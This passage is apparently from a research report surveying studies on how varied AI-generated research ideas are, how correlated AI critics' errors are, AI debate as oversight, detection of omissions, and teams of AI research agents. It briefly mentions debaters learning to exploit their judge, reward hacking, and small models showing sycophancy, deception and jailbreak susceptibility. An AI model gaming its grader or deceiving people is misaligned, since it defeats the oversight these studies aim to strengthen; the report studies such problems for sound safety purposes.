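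An average similarity of 0.7 doesn't tell a sponsor how many different ideas there are. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in *The Vendi Score* (2022), converts the similarities into an effective number of distinct items. For ten ideas, the calculation goes like this:

1. Put the similarity of every pair into a ten-by-ten table, with 1s on the diagonal, and divide every entry by ten.
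2. Find the table's eigenvalues, which are ten numbers that add up to 1. Roughly speaking, each is the share of the set's content that lies in one independent direction.
3. Calculate the entropy of these shares, which is high if they are even and low if one dominates, and raise e to that power.

For ten ideas, the score is 1 if they are all identical and 10 if they have nothing in common (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026). If every pair had a similarity of 0.72, one eigenvalue would be 0.748 and the other nine 0.028 each, giving a score of about 3.1. At a similarity of 0.64, the score would be about 3.8.

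Both measures depend on embedding similarity, which reflects subject and wording as well as the idea itself. "Heavy AI use weakens doctors' skills" and "heavy AI use does not weaken doctors' skills" are rival hypotheses, but an embedding model will probably place them close together. The measures also don't account for quality, so ten poor questions on ten subjects would get a high score.

Sorting ideas into categories and measuring how evenly they are spread is easier to interpret, but it misses differences between ideas in the same category. Researchers can also give models the literature up to some date, collect their ideas and see how many resemble papers published later. This tests how well models anticipate people's choices, so a good question that nobody took up counts as a miss.

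### Ten models instead of one

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, tested 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI on 50 papers from a workshop on AI for materials science and 52 from *PLOS Biology*. Each model read each paper and separately wrote ten one-sentence hypotheses that would extend the paper's findings.

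On the materials papers, two hypotheses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for two from different companies' models. Ten hypotheses from one model counted as 2.9 distinct ones on the Vendi score, and taking one from each of ten models raised this only to 3.6. On the biology papers, the same change raised the score from 2.6 to 3.1. Ten hypotheses about ten different papers scored 6.5 for materials and 7.4 for biology. Using ten models instead of one therefore raised the score about a fifth as much as using ten different papers did in materials science, and about a tenth as much in biology.

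Using models from rival companies made little difference. On the materials papers, two different models from one company had a similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.64 for models from different companies. Bisht and colleagues suspect that training causes the similarity, because developers adjust models toward answers that human raters prefer, and raters tend to prefer familiar ones. Their experiment is consistent with this explanation but did not test it.

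The experiment has no human comparison, so we don't know how much ten biologists would differ after reading the same paper. The models were also told to start from a gap or open question identified in the paper. Many papers name only a few, so ten people might well have picked the same one.

### Narrower than human papers

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) compares models with people, using 219,655 research ideas from AI agents in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. Each agent began with the titles and abstracts of five related papers. The study used five models and five agent frameworks, the programs that organize a model's work. The simplest framework prompted the model for one idea. Others had the model criticize its own idea, act out a discussion between a postdoc and a student, or run a tournament among competing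 hypotheses. All the frameworks prompted the model for something novel.

The average distance between ideas in the same area was 0.554 for the AI agents, 7.5% less than the 0.599 for human papers. Ideas from different models were 0.570 apart, so using different models closed about a third of the gap. The agents' ideas were more concentrated than the human papers in all of the 12 fields except mathematics.

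The 7.5% gap is not large, and part of it may come from the set-up. The agents' ideas were compared with the same human papers the agents had started from. An idea that draws on five papers will tend to lie somewhere between them, so such ideas could be closer together than the papers even if people had come up with them.

Two other results matter more for finding missing questions. The agents' ideas were closer to the five starting papers (average distance 0.32) than later human papers citing those papers were (0.41). Tang and Yang also had a language model split each idea into a question and a method. About 90% of the ideas included a method not found in the starting papers, but only 10.5% had a new question. Many human papers also apply a new method to an old question, so the 10.5% is hard to judge without the same figure for human papers. Still, the agents seem better suited to working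 through an existing agenda than to adding questions to it.

Telling the agents to be original did not solve the problem. One framework, whose instructions required an idea "unlike anything seen before", produced the ideas furthest from the starting papers, but they were also the most similar to one another.

The papers a model reads may matter as much as the choice of model. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) compared 45,000 machine-learning ideas from ten models. When a model worked from a single set of papers, its ideas were 5.6% to 17.9% less diverse than those it wrote without any literature. But when the researchers pooled ideas from different sets of papers, the ideas were 10.2% to 18.1% more diverse than those written without literature, for most ways of choosing the papers. A sponsor might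 therefore learn more by giving ten models different reading lists than by showing them all the same research plan.

Models also tend to look for the same kind of gap. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, began with 11,683 published papers and worked out which earlier studies had probably inspired each one. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier studies and asked for a new idea. A language model then sorted the human and AI ideas into seven categories by the stated reason for the research, such as a missing explanation, a contradiction or a shortage of evidence.

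Between 47% and 64% of each model's ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. If we convert Chen and colleagues' entropy figures into effective numbers, as the Vendi score does, the human ideas were spread over about six of the seven categories and the models' ideas over three to four and a half. The task probably explains some of this difference, because anyone given a handful of papers and told to find gaps across them will be tempted to link them, whereas the original authors may have started from a failed experiment or a practical problem. But all nine models leaned the same way, so adding a tenth would probably not correct the bias.

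### Anticipating next year's papers

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared research proposals written by AI with the research people went on to do. It covered four areas of AI research: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research, and world models, which predict how an environment will change. Agents running on six models searched the literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The team then collected the papers published in those areas between January and August 2026.

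A language model compared proposals with papers on five points: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. It gave more credit for agreement on a point that few papers share. Human researchers don't often match one another either. For example, the 2026 papers on machine learning systems scored 13.6 out of 100 against each other. On average the agents reached about 18% of the human level on ideas and 26% on the literature they cited. No group of agents reached half the human level on either measure in any area.

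Most groups had only 300 proposals, while the largest area had over 5,000 human papers, so the agents might have made too few attempts. Zhong and colleagues checked this with two of the models by adding proposals until each group matched the number of human papers in its area, which took up to 17 times as many proposals. The scores rose slowly and leveled off well below the human level.

In one comparison, agents using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered 36 distinct tasks when they chose freely what to work on in automated research. An equal-sized set of human papers covered 200. Agents that received topics and could read one another's proposals covered 192, so the model was able to work on the other tasks but rarely picked them.

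Zhong and colleagues conclude that the agents' main weakness is turning a problem into a concrete approach, since they take up many of the same directions as people. Their figures suggest that the choice of problem is a weakness too. The problem in one human paper matches the problem in another in about 19% to 28% of cases, depending on the area. Even the best groups of DeepSeek agents reached only 6% to 18% of that rate. Llama 4 Scout, an older model, did better, at about a third of the human rate, but human reviewers rated its proposals lowest. It may have matched more often because vague proposals are easier to match.

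### Few proposals that nothing is there

In most of these studies a computer made the comparisons. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, also had scientists rate AI-generated hypotheses. They took recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, extracted the puzzle each one addressed, and removed the authors' hypotheses. 26 models proposed hypotheses for the same puzzles. Each preprint's authors received five of these to rate, and 6,749 scientists returned usable ratings.

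The ordinary chat models produced very similar hypotheses. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, produced a wider range and differed both from one another and from people. The data do not show whether their range is as wide as people's. As in the experiment by Bisht and colleagues, the models' developers seemed to matter little, and there was no evidence that models from the same company were especially alike. Using reasoning models may therefore add more variety than using models from different companies.

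But every model, even those that could search the web, was less likely than the scientists to propose a null hypothesis, and scientists themselves rarely propose one. A null hypothesis states that there is no effect or difference, for example that a drug does not lower blood pressure. Bao and colleagues think the simplest explanation for the gap is that people mostly publish positive findings, so models learn from a record that leaves out most failures.

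This could be a serious weakness in a reviewer of research agendas, because a null hypothesis often questions something that everyone has assumed. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten imaginary safety papers that share a theory, and the missing question is whether that theory is false. A group of models with the habits that Bao and colleagues describe might be more likely to suggest an eleventh test than to ask that question.

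Published research shows some sign of the same tendency. Bao and colleagues searched the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share that reported a null finding had been rising, but it fell after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. That fits the idea that AI tools discourage null findings, although the timing alone can't establish it.

### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

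The best-known evidence that AI models give similar answers comes from everyday requests. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models requests with many possible good answers, such as "Write a metaphor about time". Different models' answers to the same request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, while random pairs of answers, usually to different requests, had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2.

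Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is far too easy, because any two sensible answers to one request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary. They instead measured the similarity between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Depending on how the critics identified different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, which the original paper had treated as a sign of convergence. The pairs in the original paper exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is smaller. The current version of Jiang and colleagues' paper describes the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

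This criticism also affects the Vendi scores. If ten different ideas typically have pairwise similarities of 0.70 to 0.72, the formula counts them as about three. Bisht and colleagues used the same embedding model as the critics and got 2.9 for one AI model and 3.6 for ten, so their ten hypotheses could have been ten different ideas in the ordinary sense. The comparison is loose, because scientific hypotheses may have a different baseline similarity from metaphors. It is safer to rely on the finding that ten models scored only slightly higher than one than to treat either score as a count of distinct ideas.

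Schaeffer and colleagues also found that a change of wording can make answers more varied. They tried five rewordings of the metaphor request on 15 models and 12 topics. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images nearly tripled a measure related to the Vendi score, from 44 to 120 for all the models' answers together, and made the most common idea less dominant. It is unclear whether this rewording also produced more ideas, because when a language model labeled the idea in each answer, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance.

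A good human baseline would settle much of this, but it is getting hard to collect one. Schaeffer and colleagues tried it on three prompts and dropped the results because they suspected that AI had written most of the answers. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, used an existing collection of answers from volunteers. They compared these with answers from 23 models to 390 requests in 13 languages. The table puts their results beside those of the two research studies, with distances converted into similarities:

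| Study | Same system asked repeatedly | Different models | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davey and colleagues, everyday requests | 0.857 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| Bisht and colleagues, materials science | 0.72 | 0.64 | Not measured |
| Bisht and colleagues, biology | 0.76 | 0.69 | Not measured |
| Tang and Yang, 12 scientific fields | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.401 |

The studies used different tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable. In each row, switching models produced more variety than asking the same model again. Switching closed about half of the gap in variety between one model and different people on everyday requests, and about a third in the study of scientific fields.

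Some of the apparent variety came from nonsense, however. Of the 253 pairs of models that Davey and colleagues compared, only eight were less alike than people. All eight involved very small models that often wrote nonsense in languages other than English, and an embedding model doesn't distinguish nonsense from originality. The people were also more alike than the models in Basque, but only in that language.

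### Would stronger models range more widely?

Many of the models in these studies are much weaker than the strongest available in late 2026. Four of the five that Tang and Yang tested are small enough to run on a single powerful computer. Zhong and colleagues used mostly fast, inexpensive models, and Bisht and colleagues ran several of theirs at a low reasoning setting. If thinking for longer widens the range of ideas, as Bao and colleagues found, these studies could underestimate the range a sponsor would get by paying for the best systems.

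The results within each study don't show a clear trend, though. GPT-5.4, the strongest model that Tang and Yang tested, had the narrowest range of ideas of the five. Those ideas were close to papers that are cited about as often as human follow-up work, so they may have been better despite being less varied. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the ideas of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were spread more evenly over the seven categories than those of the smaller models, but the larger of two related OpenAI models was more concentrated than the smaller one. These results suggest that making models more capable won't automatically make their ideas more varied, but nobody has yet run these tests on the newest models, which could differ.

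### A poor yardstick for neglected questions

Matching human papers is a strange test for a system that is supposed to find questions people overlook. A proposal to study deskilling, for example, would have matched no paper at the AI conferences that Chalkidis and Søgaard searched, so it would have lowered an agent's score. A low matching score could mean that a model's ideas are poor, or that they are good but neglected.

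Zhong and colleagues tried to find out which. Eleven experienced reviewers read 96 AI proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. Half of each set had a match in the other. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average ratings were:

| | Overall | Contribution | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI proposals with a human match | 39 | 45 | 54 |
| AI proposals without a match | 38 | 45 | 47 |
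| Human papers with an AI match | 50 | 53 | 69 |
| Human papers without a match | 49 | 55 | 72 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. Their evidence is the best available, but it is weaker than they suggest. The unmatched proposals scored no worse than the matched ones on contribution and almost the same overall. They scored lower on feasibility and likelihood of success, and reviewers in any field may underrate an unfamiliar question's chances. The scientists who rated hypotheses for Bao and colleagues cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new, and they preferred ideas that resembled their own. Zhong and colleagues' reviewers were also not really blind, as they judged 86% of the proposals to be AI-written, compared with 39% of the human papers.

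An average also hides the few proposals a sponsor would most like to see. If one unmatched proposal in 48 concerned an important neglected question, the other 47 could still bring the average down to 38. Reviewers would have to look for that proposal, and rating documents against a conference's usual criteria is a poor way to find it.

The extra variety in human ideas seems to include good ideas that AI models leave out, although the evidence comes from tasks very different from choosing research questions. Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, studied college admissions essays, suggested uses for everyday objects, and solutions to a problem between people. They measured how far each person's answer lay from what AI usually produced. The more distant answers were as good or better on all nine measures of quality, which ranged from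 creativity ratings to the essay writers' later college grades. Even when 66 models each suggested ten uses for a brick, people's suggestions spread into areas that the models had barely touched.

Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to research in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*. They asked 73 social scientists and doctoral students, and 25 models, to predict which features of academic papers go with discussing racial or gender inequality, and to propose a theory explaining the pattern. On the main predictions about race, a typical model was about as accurate as a typical person, scoring 0.42 against 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Combining predictions raised the score to 0.48 for the models and 0.58 for the people, whose theories were also more diverse. On a harder task, predicting how pairs of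 features work together on race, individual models did much better than individual people. The models' combined score was also higher than the people's on that task, though the difference could have been chance. These results suggest that human variety can be useful even when individual models are as good as individual people or better. However, the researchers chose the question for everyone, so the study did not test which questions people or models would propose.

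A more direct test would start from questions that researchers in a field later admitted they had overlooked. Researchers could ask models trained before anyone raised those questions what the field was missing, then count how many of the questions the models proposed. The frozen literature in the study by Zhong and colleagues would suit this well. The 2026 papers would then be used to identify known omissions rather than as a standard of good taste.

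In mathematics, too, AI has mostly worked on existing questions. In 2026 AI systems settled a series of open problems, some of them famous, but people had already stated these problems and supplied most of them to the AI. Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics from their argument that AI is not ready to do science alone, because software can check a proof within seconds. Tang and Yang found no shortage of breadth in mathematics, but the mathematical ideas they collected almost always kept a question from the starting papers and changed the method. The recent proofs are therefore strong evidence that AI can answer hard questions, but much weaker evidence that it would have thought to ask them.

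## AI critics: shared errors, and whether they notice omissions

An AI model that seldom thinks of new questions might still be good at criticizing someone else's list. A critic can contest a claim, for example that a certain test measures honesty, or name a question nobody has asked, such as whether the theory behind the test is true. Researchers have measured how well AI models contest claims many times, but have measured how well they name missing questions only in narrow settings.

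### How often models are wrong together

A second AI critic helps contest claims only if it catches mistakes the first one makes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. For 349 models on another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more when wrong if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more when wrong, even after controlling for company and architecture. The best critics therefore tend to share more of their remaining mistakes.

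Shared errors skew the scores when one model grades another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key, that model marked other models' mistakes as correct wherever it had made the same ones. It therefore overrated weaker models, and it also underrated stronger ones.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved forecasting questions. The error of a forecast is the stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

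A standard formula converts such a correlation into an effective number of independent judges. If n judges make errors of similar size, and every pair of judges has an error correlation of r, then averaging their judgments is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent judges. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 2.1. Adding judges soon helps very little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. A hundred such models would count as about 1.3 judges, and a hundred such people as about 4.8.

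The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models' reasoning is. Part of every forecasting error comes from the outcome, which is the same for all forecasters and can't be fully foreseen. Three forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. A fair comparison with people would need their errors on the same 568 questions, but the human range comes from other research. The three models are also several generations old.

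Correlations are lower on other tasks but still far from zero. In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025) gave five models 500 everyday calculations and found error correlations of roughly 0.40 to 0.65. The researchers, most of whom work for a company that makes online calculators, describe the models as partly complementary. By the formula, the five would count as between 1.4 and 1.9 independent judges.

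### When a second opinion helps

A sponsor who hires AI critics from different developers may still get critics whose errors overlap. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses to a prompt, then compared the choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Three Gemini models, all from Google, had a correlation of 0.42 and were equivalent to 1.6.

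How much two models' errors overlapped depended more on their capability than on their developer. The errors of a leading model and a small open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the small models were right only about 66% of the time. The mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the mixed panel did better (71% against 68%). A critic that is often wrong can easily be independent, so independence alone doesn't make a critic useful.

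Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, also varied the critic's origin. In their procedure, two models quote evidence about a claim, software checks that the quotations are real, and an auditor model judges what each quotation establishes without seeing which side proposed it. Software then derives a verdict unless the evidence is too weak. The verdicts were right 77% to 81% of the time with every auditor tested. Using an auditor from another model family did not make the errors less similar to those of a single model reading the same evidence.

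The procedure was still useful as a second opinion, because it abstained on almost half of the 300 claims. Using its verdicts where it gave them, and a single judge's answers elsewhere, raised accuracy by 3 to 10 percentage points, though it overturned 4 to 5% of the judge's correct verdicts. For the smallest judge, asking the same model five times and taking a vote did equally well at a similar cost, so the gain did not depend on having separate roles.

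Pavlíček and colleagues also cite a study that paired fifteen models as problem solvers and checkers. A checker's accuracy depended on its own ability to solve the problem, and a stronger solver's errors were much harder to catch. This complicates plans to have today's models assess their successors. A weaker critic may be more independent, but is also less likely to identify what went wrong.

### Votes and unions

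Combining critics' answers by majority vote can preserve the errors they share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model scored 90.5%, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the majority vote often selected a shared mistake. Yet at least one model was right on all but five questions (98.4%).

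Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the models collectively know almost every answer, but the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75^15). The models were clearly not guessing, since even the worst scored 58%, but the 98.4% can't show how much hidden knowledge there is to recover. With enough answers pooled, the right one is nearly certain to be among them, and the hard part is picking it out.

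A vote makes even less sense in a search for gaps. A panel answering an exam question has to choose one answer, but a list of missing questions can be any length. Suppose that each of 15 critics has an independent 10% chance of raising a certain gap. The chance that at least one of them raises it is 79%, but the chance that most of them do is about 1 in 30,000. A vote would remove the items the sponsor was hoping to find, so the sponsor should keep everything the critics raise and then sort it. Shared blind spots make this combined list less useful too, just as they do with overlapping safeguards.

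Sorting also takes work, and a model is a poor judge of its own output. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked open-weight models ten times to list every member of a set, then pooled each model's answers. The pools contained at most 55% of the correct members, and at most 10% of their entries were correct. After each model filtered its own pool, at most 17% of the remaining entries were correct. These models are small or dated, so a stronger one might sort better. A sponsor could also use a different judge and ask it something specific about each item, such as whether anyone already works on it. The sponsor should record who raised each item before merging duplicates, because any capture-recapture estimate depends on the overlap.

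### Debate before a judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two models argue opposite sides, and a person or a weaker model judges the debate. Irving's team hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. In the first experiments, the debaters revealed parts of an image to help a limited judge classify it.

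By 2024 researchers were testing debate with language models, with mixed results. According to the review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. When there was no hidden text, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly. In 2026 researchers also used debate as a training method. One group found that it led to less reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how it is graded, than ordinary AI feedback did. Another improved accuracy in mathematics, but its debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

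Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They recruited 507 people as judges and arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, which is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. When one model argued alone for an assigned answer, accuracy did not improve (51% before and 49% after).

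AI judges benefited less reliably. In one setting GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, which could have been chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help. In panels of copies of one model, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favorable to AI judges, but it concerns subjects where answers can be checked.

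In all this work, someone other than the debaters sets the question. Carro and colleagues assigned each debater one of two fixed statements. A debater who pointed out that both statements missed the main issue would gain nothing, because the judge still had to choose one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes a protocol with worst-case guarantees, but its debaters also argue about a question set for them, which is whether a given output is correct.

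A debater gains by raising an omission only if it changes the answer to the question being debated. In a debate about whether a certain test measures honesty, neither side would benefit from mentioning that few people study deskilling. But if the question is whether ten papers show that a model is not scheming, the debater arguing "no" could win by pointing out that all ten rest on the same untested theory.

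A sponsor could therefore have AI models debate whether an agenda leaves out anything important. One debater would name something important that the agenda lacks, and the other would argue that the agenda already covers it or that it doesn't matter. Every agenda leaves something out, so the first debater would always win unless the judge also decided how much the omission matters. The debaters should probably run on different models, since two copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things. They would still be arguing assigned sides, and in groups of people, assigned dissent stimulates less thought than sincere dissent. None of the debate experiments above tried anything like this.

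### Whether AI reviewers notice what is missing

Models are much better at objecting to what is on the page than at noticing what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether they could identify text that had been removed from a document, and they did badly. They did much better when a placeholder marked each gap. One explanation is that a language model attends to the text in front of it, and a gap provides nothing to attend to.

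In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), who work for a company with an AI evaluation product, tested whether AI judges notice omissions in medical notes of the kind that AI "scribes" draft from recorded consultations. They took accurate notes and either removed one fact, such as an allergy, or added or altered one. An AI judge then compared each note with the transcript, scoring the flawed and accurate versions separately. Ordinary judges gave the flawed version the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but 50% to 63% of the time when one had been removed, where 50% is chance.

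Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with answer keys, which are lists of all the acceptable answers to a question. They removed two correct entries from some lists, added two wrong ones to others and left the rest alone. The reviewer, GPT-5.1, could propose additions and removals. The table shows how often each reviewer caught the planted error, and how often it raised the same kind of complaint when nothing was wrong:

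| Planted error | Reviewer | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact missing from a medical note | Best ordinary judge with false alarms under 10% | 8% | 7% |
| Fact missing from a medical note | One prompt that lists the facts, then checks each | 37% | 6% |
| Fact missing from a medical note | Several steps that list the facts, then check each | 25% | 3% |
| Word missing from a list defined by a simple rule | GPT-5.1 | 64% | 54% |
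| Wrong word added to such a list | GPT-5.1 | 94% | 64% |
| Word missing from a list of synonyms | GPT-5.1 | 57% | 84% |
| Wrong word added to a list of synonyms | GPT-5.1 | 86% | 65% |

GPT-5.1 recovered 57% of the missing synonyms, but it also proposed additions to 84% of the lists that needed none. The two figures are not quite comparable, because any addition counts as a false alarm, while only the right word counts as a recovery. Still, a sponsor could not tell from such a reviewer's suggestions whether anything was missing.

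False alarms matter more when omissions are uncommon. If 300 of 1,000 medical notes lacked a fact, the best ordinary judge would flag about 25 of them and 46 complete notes, so most of its flags would be wrong. The single prompt that lists facts first would flag about 111 incomplete notes and 43 complete ones.

That prompt has the model list the facts the transcript establishes, then look for each one in the note, so it checks for specific facts instead of searching for whatever is missing. Fox and colleagues also tried rewording the instructions, changing the scoring, asking eight times and combining the answers, and letting software optimize the prompt, but these did little. Doctors may not have the same trouble with omissions. In an earlier study of AI-drafted messages to patients, they caught roughly a quarter to a third of omissions, about the same share as for other errors.

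Extra reasoning helps when there is a rule to follow. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 could list nearly all the words that satisfied a stated rule. Writing a set of tests for a computer program is harder because no rule generates the tests, and reasoning helped Claude but not GPT-5.1 with that task. A research agenda is more like the set of tests, since no rule generates its questions either.

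Chen and colleagues also explain why no reviewer, human or machine, can certify that a list is complete without checking every candidate. Suppose a reviewer can always tell whether an item she names belongs on the list. If the list is missing an item she never names, she will see the same results as if it were complete. Repeated review can give a misleading impression of progress, since each round removes wrong entries but leaves the gaps. In a working system that had an adversarial review stage and had scored 43,227 items, the answer keys contained ten times as many wrong omissions as wrong inclusions.

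### Missing experiments, hazards and questions

Missing experiments are closer to what research sponsors care about. In *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) altered papers on language processing so that each had a known weakness, such as too few comparison methods, a narrow choice of datasets or no test of what each component contributes. Models were told which aspect of the paper to examine and had to name the weakness. They often fell short, though giving them related papers helped. Because the models had to produce a criticism, the task could not show how often they would make none when a paper had nothing missing.

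*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) measured detection and false-alarm rates for errors in a paper's text, not for omissions. The researchers planted 357 mathematical, arithmetic, citation and consistency errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The best systems caught 71% of them in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, and most of the 12 systems had false-alarm rates below 10%. The choice of model mattered most. With a one-sentence prompt to referee the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught about 60% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. Long, detailed instructions raised Claude to 53% and Gemini to 37% but barely changed GPT-5.5. The researchers did not test judgments of a paper's significance or novelty because these are harder to quantify.

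The lack of an answer key makes it especially hard to reward a new question. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey, notes that one benchmark of published errors counted any criticism that matched no known error as a false alarm, even if it was true. Under that scoring, a reviewer that named an important experiment nobody had thought of would lose marks. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) avoids this by not measuring false alarms, but the reviewer would still gain nothing for naming the experiment. The paper adds that errors planted by a language model may be easy for other language models to see.

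No published study seems to report both how often AI reviewers detect questions missing from a research agenda and how often they raise false alarms. An experimenter could give AI reviewers the same deletion test as human dissenters, and leave some agendas whole to measure false alarms. Specialists would have to read every suggestion that matched no deleted question, since some might point to real gaps.

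A sponsor can borrow the method that worked on medical notes. One model would list what the goal requires without seeing the agenda, and another would check the agenda for each item. This should be good at finding omitted questions that follow from the stated goal, but it depends on the first list, and models differ widely in how much they include. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) used models to carry out a standard engineering method for finding hazards, and their thoroughness varied more than threefold across five companies' models. In one analysis, Claude Opus 4.8 identified 15 hazards. The checks found that each was linked to at least one unsafe action, but they could not show whether the model had missed any hazards.

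## Teams of AI researchers, and teams of people and AI

An AI critic only comments on an agenda, but developers have also begun to run teams of AI agents that do the research themselves. A team whose members try very different things might find questions that a critic would miss. Two experiments at Anthropic measured how much the work within such teams varies and whether that variety helps.

### Nine agents on one problem

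*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on how to train a strong model with labels from a weaker model that is often wrong. This stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

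The agents worked separately but could read one another's findings and code. For one team, the researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that read a model's internal activity, or reweighting the training data. A second team of nine got no such directions, and its members soon settled on similar ideas. They made much less progress, though they still scored almost triple the human result, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

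To track the variety of ideas, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort each one into one of eleven families of method, such as self-training (where a model learns from its own predictions) or filtering the data. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' spread over the families. For each family, take the share p of agents working on it, multiply p by log₂(1/p), and add up the results. With nine agents:

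- If all nine are on self-training, the entropy is 0 bits.
- If five are on self-training, two on data filtering and one each on two other families, it is about 1.7 bits.
- If each is on a different family, it is about 3.2 bits.

Raising 2 to the entropy gives the effective number of families, which is 1, 3.2 and 9 in these cases. The undirected team's entropy collapsed early, while the directed team kept exploring many families. The measure is coarse, since any new kind of method goes into a family called "other".

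The comparison has two weaknesses. It included only one team of each kind. The starting points also gave the directed team expert hints about where to look, so some of the gain may have come from those hints rather than from variety.

In trials during development, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance for the agents to carry out. This more detailed guidance worked much worse, partly because too many of the ideas were about self-training.

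### Ten failures and little gain from breadth

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to fix one known failure in a small model, such as sycophancy, deception, or giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful help). They used ten failures, each with three to five benchmarks, and a method scored well only if it improved every benchmark. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all.

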